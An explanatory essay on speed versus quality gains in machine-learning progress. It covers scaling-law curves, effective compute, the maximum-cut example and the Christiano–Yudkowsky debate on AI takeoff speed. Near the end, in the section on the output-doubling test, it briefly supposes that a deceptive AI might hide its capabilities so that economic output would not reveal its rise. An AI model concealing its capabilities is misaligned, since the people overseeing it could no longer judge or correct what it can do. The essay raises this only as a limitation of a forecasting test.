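# Speed gains, quality gains and sudden jumps in machine-learning progress

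## The question and the background it needs

Machine-learning programs acquire a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The methods have improved for decades. Some improvements let researchers reach a familiar result with less computing, while others seem to give results that earlier methods did not. People have long disagreed about how much of the field's progress comes from each kind. The answer matters for forecasting because the two kinds lead to different expectations about how suddenly AI systems can become more capable.

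### Training, compute and loss

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model, for instance, takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training repeats the same steps many times. The computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error in its predictions, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce that error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the better direction.

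A model's loss is its average prediction error, so lower is better. For a language model, the loss on one token is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and 2.30 if it was one tenth. For image classifiers, a major focus of the field a decade ago, researchers more often reported the classification error, the share of images the model labels wrongly.

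Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, so a model with ten billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Inference compute is the number of operations used each time the finished model runs. By a similar rule, the same model needs about 20 billion operations for every token it reads or writes. Training happens once and inference happens with every use, and a new method can reduce the compute for one without changing the other. People still mix the two up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates that costs halve about every six to eight months, and argues that they agree by coincidence, since two concern training and the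 third concerns inference.

A speed gain lets a new method reach the same result as the old one with less compute. For example, a training recipe that reaches the same loss with a third of the FLOP is a threefold speed gain. In 2020, OpenAI compared the effect of such gains to inflation, because a given amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012, and anyone comparing the two years has to adjust for that, as with dollars. A quality gain reaches a result that the old method could not reach with any amount of compute, or with any affordable amount.

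That definition is imprecise because what counts as "affordable" depends on who is paying and when. What a university group could not afford in 2014 may be a small item in a company's budget today, so a change can look like a quality gain when it appears and turn out to be a speed gain once somebody spends enough on the old method.

### The question as it was put in 2014

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a book about machines that would far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. That autumn the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran an online reading group on the book. Members would cover about half a chapter a week and discuss it in comments on the forum LessWrong, according to the announcement, *superintelligence reading group*. The host, Katja Grace,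 opened the first session on 16 September (*Superintelligence Reading Group*, Grace 2014).

By mid-October the group had reached Bostrom's chapter on the forms superintelligence might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, though it may be no faster at the tasks they can do.

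The post for that session, *Superintelligence 5*, illustrates the difference with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster or by baking a better cake. It also points out that speed has a natural unit. A person who works ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but it is much less clear what it would mean to think ten times as well.

A commenter on the post asked whether the distinction holds up. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, so perhaps a quality superintelligence is only a very fast one. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science, replied that speed and quality differ as ways of improving a system. Steady gains in speed steadily reduce the time a system needs for each task, while steady gains in quality may suddenly reduce the time it needs for certain tasks.

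Christiano saw the same two kinds of change in machine learning, where some new methods lower the classification error and others reach a similar error sooner. He asked whether researchers were really seeing gains in quality, or gains in speed together with "an unwillingness to do fine-tuning for really expensive algorithms". He wrote that the second explanation was consistent with what he knew of the field.

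In 2014 Christiano used "fine-tuning" to mean choosing the settings that a method needs before training starts, such as the size of the model or the size of each parameter shift. The term has since come to mean further training of a finished model on new data. The usual way to choose settings is to train many times with different ones and keep the best run, which multiplies the compute needed. Suppose an old method uses 100 units of compute per run, a new one uses 1 unit, and a laboratory has 100 units for each. The new method gets a hundred attempts, while the old one gets a single attempt with settings little better than a guess and will probably do worse. The published comparison then shows a lower error for the new method, which looks like a gain in quality. Yet the old method might have matched it with 10,000 units, in which case the methods really differed in how much compute they needed.

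### Cutting a graph

Christiano's example of a true quality gain came from outside machine learning. A graph here is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). The maximum-cut problem is to divide the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run from one group to the other. Checking every division is impractical for all but small graphs. A graph with 100 vertices has 2^99 possible divisions, or about 6 × 10^29, and a machine that checked a billion billion per second would need about 20,000 years.

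Computer scientists therefore look for fast algorithms that guarantee a certain fraction of the maximum on every graph. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size. Half of the maximum is easy to guarantee. An algorithm can place the vertices one at a time, putting each on whichever side cuts at least half of its edges to the vertices already placed. Each edge comes up exactly once, so the final cut contains at least half of all the edges, and the maximum cannot exceed the total number of edges. For about two decades, nobody found a fast algorithm with a substantially better guarantee for general graphs.

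In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published one that guarantees about 0.878 of the maximum. It first solves an easier problem and then converts the solution. In the easier problem, each vertex gets an arrow of length one that can point in any direction in a many-dimensional space, instead of being placed on one of two sides. If the arrows at the two ends of an edge form an angle θ, the edge scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 0 if the arrows coincide and 1 if they are opposite. Semidefinite programming, an optimization technique that runs fast in the sense above, finds the arrows with the highest total score. That total is at least as large as the maximum cut, because any division of the vertices corresponds to a choice of arrows along one line.

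The algorithm then splits the space with a random plane through the centre and groups the vertices by which side they fall on. The plane separates two arrows at an angle θ with probability θ/180°. At every angle this probability is at least 0.878 times the edge's score (the worst case is near 134 degrees), so the cut contains, on average, at least 0.878 of the maximum.

For example, no division of a triangle's corners can cut all three edges, so the maximum is 2. The best arrows are 120 degrees apart, so each edge scores 0.75 and the total is 2.25, slightly more than any real cut achieves. A random slice separates each pair of arrows with probability two thirds, so it cuts 2 edges on average, which equals the true maximum.

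The task Christiano named was to find a cut within 15% of the maximum. Before Goemans and Williamson, every known method that guaranteed this on all graphs became impractically slow as the graph grew. Their algorithm guaranteed it and was fast. No earlier fast algorithms had guaranteed 60% and then 70% of the maximum, and a forecaster who extrapolated from the previous twenty years would have predicted a guarantee close to 50%.

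Whether the new algorithm counts as a quality gain depends on what it is compared with. The procedure that places vertices one by one stops after placing the last vertex, so it gains nothing from a bigger computer and its guarantee stays at one half. Compared with that procedure, the new algorithm is a quality gain in the strictest sense. Exhaustive search always finds the maximum eventually, so compared with it, the new algorithm gives up a little accuracy for an enormous speed gain, which grows with the size of the graph.

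The jump to 0.878 was in a worst-case guarantee, which holds even for the hardest graph. On ordinary graphs, practical rules of thumb often found good cuts well before 1995, for example by moving single vertices to the other side as long as the cut kept growing. Even a random division comes close to the maximum on a large graph in which a coin toss decided whether to join each pair of vertices. A record of the cuts that engineers obtained in practice might therefore have shown no jump at all. Machine learning is closer to that situation, since researchers there measure average error on test data and seldom have guarantees of any kind. The example shows that a new algorithm can bring a sudden gain in quality, but it is weak evidence that new learning methods usually do.

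The 1995 gain is also the last of its kind so far for this problem. In the 2000s complexity theorists showed that no fast algorithm can guarantee better than 0.878 if the Unique Games Conjecture holds and P does not equal NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions a fast algorithm can check. Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can be satisfied at once from those in which almost none can. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP.

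OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof implies that, for a whole series of optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than the approximation semidefinite programming gives. On the same blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, he quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that OpenAI also has direct proofs of this limit for maximum cut that do not use the conjecture. These results rule out efficient algorithms only if P ≠ NP. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but Aaronson (2026) still treats P ≠ NP as a conjecture in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

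Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a cut within 10% of the maximum on every graph. The best guarantee was near half the maximum for two decades, then rose to 0.878 of the maximum in a single step, and it will not rise further.

### Buying quality with speed

In the same thread, a participant who posted as SteveG challenged Christiano's distinction, pointing out that speed can improve quality. An experimenter can lower the error rate by running more trials, and a clinical study with an old-fashioned statistical design can match the reliability of one with a cleverer design by enrolling more patients. SteveG also noted that pure speed gains can be abrupt. For a million items, replacing a search that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n cuts the work from a trillion steps to about 20 million. Someone who uses that search to look through possible designs or theorems might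 well mistake the result for better thinking.

The objection is sound, but the amount of repetition needed to improve quality varies enormously. In a clinical study it is moderate. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so halving the error takes four times as many patients. In maximum cut it can be impossibly large. A chain of 101 vertices has 100 edges, and a division that alternates the vertices between the two sides cuts all of them. A random division cuts 50 edges on average and reaches 85 about once in four trillion attempts. For a chain with 1,000 edges and a target of 850, the expected number of attempts exceeds 10^118. Any sensible method solves a chain immediately, so these figures show only how much blind repetition it takes to replace an idea. For AI systems, many runs of a weaker model might stand in for a stronger one, but experiments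 are needed to find out how many.

Another participant, Sebastian Hagen, objected to the premise that had started the thread. He argued that a fast computer is of little use to someone who does not know which program to run on it, just as a monkey with an unlimited computer could not use it to get bananas. Grace drew a similar line between an agent that could perform any task if somebody supplied the procedure and an agent that can find the procedure for itself. For machine learning, this means that extra compute can make up for a weaker method only where a workable method already exists. Bostrom's position allows for both sides. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises it, the forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks directly, but each could eventually produce the others, so indirectly they can all do the same things.

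Christiano raised the question because of what it implies for a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. The group discussed that scenario the following week. *Superintelligence 6* sets out Bostrom's argument that the growth of intelligence equals the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. A run of quality gains would mean low recalcitrance, because ability would rise in large steps for little additional effort.

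Progress is easier to forecast if it consists mainly of speed gains. Suppose that methods become three times as efficient every year. A new method that is nine times as efficient then delivers two years of ordinary progress at once, which is a real jump but one of definite size. A laboratory could also have got the same result earlier by spending nine times as much on the old method, so expensive demonstrations could warn forecasters of what would soon be cheap. A quality gain like the one Goemans and Williamson found can't be measured this way, because no increase in the old method's budget would match it. For the same reason, there is no expensive version to observe beforehand.

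## How speed and quality gains look on a scaling curve

Speed gains and quality gains change a method's scaling curve in different ways. For a fixed training recipe, researchers usually describe the curve with the formula

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches but never passes. The second term is the reducible loss, which more compute can remove. The coefficient A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate E, A and a by training a series of models with increasing amounts of compute and finding the values that best fit the results.

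A hypothetical method with E = 1.8, A = 100 and a = 0.1 reaches a loss of 2.8 with 10^20 FLOP, 2.2 with 10^24 and 1.9 with 10^30. Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes 1,024 times the compute. The exponent of 0.1 is realistic. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured 0.093 for Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and cite values up to 0.154 from other groups.

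A new method can lower the coefficient, raise the exponent or lower the floor.

### A lower coefficient

To compare two methods, pick a loss and work out how much compute each needs to reach it. The old method's compute divided by the new method's is the compute-equivalent gain. Rearranging the formula gives C = (A/(L − E))^(1/a). If the new method has a smaller A but the same E and a, the loss cancels in the division and leaves

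gain = (A_old/A_new)^(1/a)

The gain is the same at every scale. The two methods appear as parallel lines on a log-log graph of reducible loss against compute.

Because a is small, 1/a is large, and a slight reduction in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. With a = 0.1, if a new method lowers reducible loss by 10%, the old method would need (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.9 times, the compute to match it. For a 20% reduction, it would need about 9.3 times the compute, even though at 10^24 FLOP in the example this lowers the total loss only from 2.20 to 2.12. The factor depends heavily on the exponent. With a = 0.15, a 20% reduction is equivalent to only 4.4 times the compute.

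Christiano divides machine-learning results into methods that lower the error and methods that reach a similar error sooner, but the same change can do both. Such a change gives a lower loss for the same amount of compute and reaches the same loss with less compute.

Not every speed gain can be used to improve the best models. Anson Ho (2026), writing in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can cut the compute needed to train the small model many times over. But if the largest existing model took 10^25 FLOP to train, using another 10^25 FLOP to distill it would not produce a better model, because distillation saves compute only on results that a larger model has already achieved.

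### A steeper curve

If the exponents differ, the gain changes with scale. Suppose the old method uses compute C and the new one matches it with C/f(C), which is how Gundlach and colleagues define the gain. The floors are equal, so the reducible losses must match:

A_new·(C/f)^(−a_new) = A_old·C^(−a_old)

Solving for the new method's compute gives C/f = (A_new/A_old)^(1/a_new)·C^(a_old/a_new). Dividing C by this gives

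f(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/a_new)·C^(1 − a_old/a_new)

If the old and new exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is again constant. The gain grows without limit as C grows if the new exponent is larger.

For example, let the exponent rise from 0.1 to 0.125 and the coefficient from 100 to 316. The curves cross at 10^20 FLOP, where the gain is 1. The gain is 10 when the old method uses 10^25 FLOP and 100 when the old method uses 10^30. At 10^15 FLOP the gain is 0.1, so the new method needs ten times as much compute as the old one. A laboratory that compared the two only at that scale would discard the method that is better above 10^20 FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that one experiment at any scale is enough to measure a constant gain, while a scale-dependent gain requires experiments at many scales.

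A steeper curve is still a speed gain in the strict sense, because with enough compute the old method can reach every loss that the new one reaches. But that much compute may be unaffordable. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the example, the old method would need about 32 times as much compute to match a new-method run of 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, nobody could afford a run that large for about two years, and until then the improvement would in practice be a quality gain.

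OpenAI conceded a related point about its 2020 measurements, which tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The first method to achieve a result may have cut the compute required from "totally infeasible" to merely high, and a measure that starts from that first success leaves out this reduction.

### A lower floor

If E falls from 1.8 to 1.7 while A and a stay the same, the new method can reach losses between 1.7 and 1.8, which the old method can't reach with any amount of compute. Making these losses reachable is the only pure quality gain that the formula allows. For losses above 1.8, the new method has a finite compute-equivalent gain, which rises steeply as the loss approaches 1.8.

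The table compares the three changes. For a given amount of compute spent on the new method, each row shows how many times as much compute the old method would need to reach the same loss.

| Compute spent on the new method (FLOP) | Lower coefficient (A from 100 to 80) | Steeper curve (a from 0.1 to 0.125, A from 100 to 316) | Lower floor (E from 1.8 to 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 9.3 | 1 | 2.9 |
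| 10^24 | 9.3 | 10 | 18 |
| 10^26 | 9.3 | 32 | 160 |
| 10^28 | 9.3 | 100 | 21,000 |
| 10^30 | 9.3 | 316 | no amount is enough |

Up to about 10^24 FLOP, the lower floor looks much like a steeper curve. Researchers with data only from that range could easily mistake one for the other.

Part of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some average loss, called the entropy of the text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that if two methods both predict as well as possible given unlimited data and compute, they must have the same floor, which is this entropy. A new method can therefore lower the floor only if the old method's floor is above the entropy.

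A shortage of data can have that effect. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of text, with no limit on compute. They first followed the standard practice of training larger models and repeating the text, which gave a best loss of 3.75. Beyond a certain point this approach made the loss worse, because the models learned peculiarities of the training text that did not carry over to new text. They then used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, and the loss fell smoothly with model size towards an estimated floor of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, and making each model larger, lowered the estimated floor to 3.17.

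No amount of extra compute would take the standard recipe from 3.75 to 3.17, so the improvement is a quality gain in terms of compute. But Kim and colleagues also estimate that the standard recipe could reach 3.17 with 5.17 times as much text, which makes the improvement a speed gain in terms of data. The step from 3.75 to 3.43 came from better settings, mainly for weight decay, which suggests that a badly tuned old method can appear to have a higher floor than it does.

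Similar limits appear in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Performance is a pass rate, which cannot exceed 1, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the pass rate before training and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In experiments with an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, some changes mainly affected speed. One way of generating answers while training continued reached about the same ceiling as the usual way, but sooner. Other changes moved the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised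 the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that did well with little compute had lower ceilings than the alternatives.

These are quality gains only for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a higher ceiling, so a laboratory might also have passed 0.61 by applying the old recipe to a bigger model. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that a benchmark score can also rise because the measurement changed, with no change in the ceiling or the speed of approach.

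### Effective compute and jumps measured in years

Forecasters often combine spending and speed gains into one quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. If a new method is ten times as efficient as the reference, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for investment in hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10.

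This multiplication assumes that a speed gain is equally large at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) objects that past algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs. The paper gives an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. If compute stays fixed at T, capability stops rising at T², however good the algorithms become.

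Where the assumption holds, a sudden gain converts into years of ordinary progress:

years = log(one-off multiplier) / log(yearly growth of compute × yearly growth of efficiency)

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Ho's personal best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter is that efficiency, including gains from better data, grows tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about fiftyfold a year, so a sudden tenfold gain equals log 10/log 50 = 0.59 years of growth, or about seven months. It equals 12 months at the low end of the efficiency range and 5 months at the high end. At the slower rates that forecasters used until recently, 4.1-fold a year for compute and threefold for efficiency, it equals 11 months.

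A given multiplier represents fewer years of progress when the trend is faster. At fiftyfold a year, a sudden hundredfold gain equals 14 months of progress, and a ten-year jump would need a multiplier of about 10^17. The earlier example counted a ninefold gain as two years of progress because it considered only efficiency, not the growth of compute.

If a gain changes with scale, the number of years it is equivalent to changes too. The lower floor in the table is equivalent to about 16 months for a laboratory that uses 10^26 FLOP and two and a half years for one that uses 10^28. At 10^30 FLOP, the gain can't be converted into years because no multiplier is large enough to match it.

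### Why one improvement can have several sizes

Unless the gain is constant, its size depends on the performance level at which researchers measure it. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes an analysis of image classification by Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) in which the time for the required compute to halve differed by a factor of ten depending on the accuracy chosen. Fitting a single statistical model to all levels avoids having to choose a level, but it requires a lot of data and assumes a particular shape for the curve.

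The measured speed gain also depends on whether the comparison scales the old method up or the new one down. In the example with the lower floor, the old method reaches a loss of 1.9 with a budget of 10^30 FLOP, and the new one reaches the same loss with 1,024 times less compute. Scaling the new method down therefore gives a gain of about a thousandfold. With the full budget, the new method reaches a loss of 1.8, which the old one can't reach with any amount of compute, so scaling the old method up gives an infinite gain.

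One way to estimate algorithmic progress is to scale a new method down until it only matches an older model, then measure how much less compute it needs. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* predicts that the compute needed for an existing capability will fall by a factor of about 20 in a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. This estimate does not show how much compute the old methods would need to match the newest models.

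The measured gain also depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. Someone using LSTMs as the baseline could therefore report rapid progress for years without discovering anything new.

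The irreducible loss is the hardest constant to estimate, because small experiments end at losses far above it. Suppose researchers have results only between 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP. In that range, the invented curve with E = 1.8, A = 100 and a = 0.1 never differs by more than 0.01 from one with E = 1.6, A = 77.4 and a = 0.091. Yet the first curve reaches a loss of 2.05 at about 10^26 FLOP, while the second reaches it with roughly 28 times less compute.

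Fits to real data have the same weakness. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training results and looked for curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest run, the most extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a target loss, depending on the data set. Some of this spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But on artificial data, two curves whose fitting error was within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. At fiftyfold growth a year, factors of 14 to 146 correspond to 8 to 15 months of progress.

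The best-known scaling formula for language models also turned out to have the wrong floor. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and estimated the floor, E, at 1.69. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a published graph and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original estimate was wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. The correction of about 0.12 is larger than the drop in the floor that kept the old method in the table from catching up, so an apparent quality gain of that size could be a fitting error.

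Gundlach and colleagues set E at 1.9 for every method, since the entropy of the text does not depend on the model. This keeps errors in E from distorting the comparison, but it also assumes that no method lowers the floor. When they let E vary, the best-fitting values for both LSTMs and Transformers were close to 1.9. This is only weak evidence that the floors are equal, because their largest model had 29 million parameters and none of their runs reached a loss near the floor.

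## The case that progress is mostly speed gains and limited spending

Christiano's 2014 suggestion leads to the general view that most new machine-learning methods produce results that older ones could have produced at greater cost. Researchers compare methods on limited budgets, which makes the cheaper ones look better. If a result is valuable enough, though, somebody will pay for the slow version before a fast one exists. Capability then grows with compute and money, and new ideas moderately increase what a given budget can achieve.

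### Old results at lower cost

In late 2021 Christiano debated the speed of AI progress with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects far more abrupt progress than Christiano does. A reader commenting on one of the published transcripts asked about sudden improvements in algorithms and gave the example of sorting n items, which takes about n² steps with insertion sort and about n log n with merge sort.

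Christiano replied that such leaps are rare even in small fields, if one measures performance on problems of a size that people actually run. In areas such as convex optimization and graph algorithms, he wrote, researchers usually find a fairly good algorithm quickly and then improve it slowly. He guessed that, on a log scale, about 10% of progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps and 90% from relatively smooth improvement. He expected the share from jumps to shrink as the test of what people care about became stricter.

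On a log scale, successive factors of improvement add up. If algorithms for some problem became a million times as fast, and jumps accounted for 10% of the gain on this scale, then jumps alone would have made the algorithms about 4 times as fast and small steps alone about 250,000 times as fast.

Christiano offered the estimate casually and added that his knowledge of the subject wasn't deep. The estimate is also an average over many problems, so it doesn't limit the size of the largest jump. If one problem in ten made all its progress in a single leap and the other nine improved smoothly by the same amount, the share would still be 10%.

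He wrote that jumps occur, as exceptions, when an algorithm already works well in practice but not in the worst case, when someone insists on a guarantee just above what the old method offers, and in very specialised problems. His own example from 2014, the maximum cut problem, fits the first two descriptions.

The history of sorting also fits his view. The reader who had raised it cited Donald Knuth's account, in which the 1890 US census already used a fast method, radix sort, with a combination of machines and human labour. John von Neumann wrote down merge sort in 1945, at about the time Konrad Zuse wrote down the slower insertion sort. Fast methods therefore did not follow a long period of slow sorting. The reader conceded that performance changes more smoothly than ideas do, because turning an idea into performance takes money and work.

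### Comparisons on a small budget

The debate also included a good example of how a small budget can obscure the size of a gain. Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a new program that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. Its average score was 2.7 times the previous best for that amount of play. Yudkowsky at first believed DeepMind's older program MuZero had trained on 200 million frames, and he thought the result refuted Christiano's view outright. He later corrected the figure. MuZero-Reanalyze, a more efficient version that replays past frames, had used 200 million, while MuZero without replays needed 20 billion.

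A ratio of scores does not show how large a speed gain is. Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that the useful number was how many frames the older program would need to match the new one. Yudkowsky asked the paper's first author, who replied that the team had not measured it because the long runs would take too much time and money. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, extended a published graph and estimated that MuZero-Reanalyze would need about four times as many frames.

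Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of fourfold and twofold, which would make another fourfold gain nothing unusual. Yudkowsky accepted that software normally improves fourfold over two years. DeepMind had put little effort into learning from so few frames, and it soon published similar results.

As this view would predict, nobody had done the expensive run of the old method that would have settled the matter. Without that run, the fourfold figure is uncertain, since it comes from extending a line on a graph. The figure also measures a saving in data, and Christiano expected this combination of techniques to save data by using more compute. The case shows that an apparent leap can be smaller than it first looks. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to give old methods the same tuning budget as new ones.

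### Paying for the slow version first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, explained why he expects expensive or inferior versions of a technology to appear early. A slightly worse version is usually easier to make. If many people are trying to make the technology and the worse version is almost as good, then "someone will figure out how to do the worse version" first, as quoted in *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*. By this reasoning, a weaker AI that already changes the world a great deal should appear before any AI that can transform it within months. That weaker AI should in turn have a predecessor that is only a little weaker.

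The argument fails where a slightly worse version of a technology is much less useful. Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, because a device that falls just short of a chain reaction destroys nothing. Aviation is a milder case. Aeroplanes had been improving for years, but one that could fly only most of the way across the Atlantic was no use for the crossing. The first that could cross nonstop was much faster than any ship, so the record crossing time fell abruptly.

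Such cases are a minority, though not a tiny one. Katja Grace's team searched 38 historical trends and found ten events that caused large jumps, according to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*. The team had chosen the trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid that bias and estimated the frequency at 24%. AI researcher Rohin Shah, who took part in the discussions, argued for a much lower figure for AI, perhaps 5%. He saw no reason to expect a jump in AI comparable to the one people had for nuclear weapons, which used entirely new physics. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman also sided with Christiano and noted that nuclear weapons were extreme even within Grace's collection.

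Christiano expects smooth progress only in qualities that people are trying to improve. Humans gained the ability to do science quickly by evolutionary standards, but he points out that evolution was never selecting for it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years before opening a sales department. Its sales would leap, but only because it had overlooked something obvious. AI developers want useful systems and are unlikely to overlook a simple change that makes their product ten times better.

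In the comments under the 2021 debate, Christiano wrote that new ideas usually start out worse than what they replace and need a lot of work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may notice a new approach until it has overtaken the old one, but he expects people in a large field to invest heavily well before that point. Observers can then see a smooth curve of progress for each approach and estimate when the two will cross. He gave solar power, digital computers, deep learning and early cars as examples.

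Suppose a new approach starts at a tenth of the old one's performance and improves fourfold a year, while the old one improves twofold. The new approach catches up after about 3.3 years. From then on, the best available performance grows fourfold a year instead of twofold, but it does not jump when the new approach takes over. Christiano allowed for exceptions, such as a technology whose fixed costs are so high that nobody can build a small version.

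Yudkowsky's reply is the most serious challenge to this part of the argument. He grants that some weaker AI will come first, but its results may not persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on a larger version. A precursor can contain nearly all the necessary ideas and still attract hardly any money. Then nobody pays for the slow version, and the last improvement arrives while a great deal of money that could go into the field is still unspent.

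Another reader of the debate made the same point about cars. Early cars were worse than horses, so they received little attention for years, and someone who had invested in horses could still be surprised. The neglect also left more room for rapid growth once money moved from horses to cars. A comment under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* adds that people may take a long time to notice a big breakthrough, letting unused potential build up in the meantime.

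Christiano agreed that his view depends on this point. He predicted that the line of research leading to transformative AI would be well funded beforehand, with more people working on it than worked on language models in 2021. He argued that even a mediocre AI becomes enormously valuable once it can do some research and development, so investors need not wait for anything close to the final system. He also said that important AI applications arising from clever insights in fields where few people work would be evidence against his view.

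Language models have since become a far more crowded field. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they use about 3,000 times as much compute after five years. Yudkowsky's objection therefore has little force against methods that resemble today's, but it is much stronger for an unfamiliar method that does badly in small experiments, because laboratories may drop it before anyone funds a large-scale test.

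### The output-doubling test

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano made a testable forecast that there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output currently grows nearly 3% a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. If the four-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is slow by this definition, and people will live through a period of extraordinary growth before the most extreme changes arrive.

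"Slow" is relative here. If the growth rate itself rises by the same factor every year, and x is one divided by that factor, then the logarithm of output rises in proportion to 1 − x during the first one-year doubling and x − x^5 over the four years before it. Those four years also contain a full doubling if x − x^5 is at least as large as 1 − x. This holds when x is above about 0.52, meaning the growth rate rises by a factor of less than about two each year. At that limit, the economy would go from today's growth to the end of its first one-year doubling in a little over five years.

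AI Impacts, Grace's research group, applied the same test to estimates of past world output. Before doubling in a given number of years, output appears to have first doubled over a period four times as long, except between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably also between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Christiano had believed there were no exceptions, and he admitted the mistake when a reader pointed it out. He suspected that later revisions would make the ancient jumps look less abrupt. The data for such early periods are mostly population estimates combined with an assumption that output per person was roughly constant.

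Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three. In the comments on the debate, Christiano put it at about 30%, and gave 10 to 20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expects.

The test measures the economy, so it can mislead us about the technology. As Alexander explains, regulators might delay self-driving cars and other useful products for years, and a deceptive AI might hide what it can do. Economic output could then stay close to its old trend while capability rose smoothly and quickly. Whether the forecast succeeded or failed, the result would not prove whether progress had consisted of speed gains or a new algorithm had caused a jump.

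### Moderate multipliers and sudden spending

In the 2021 debate, Christiano guessed that a year of software progress helped about as much as doubling the hardware. He said that one should expect roughly a twofold cut in training time after some people at Google had thought about architectures for a while. He doubted that the invention of the Transformer would stand out on a graph of translation quality over time.

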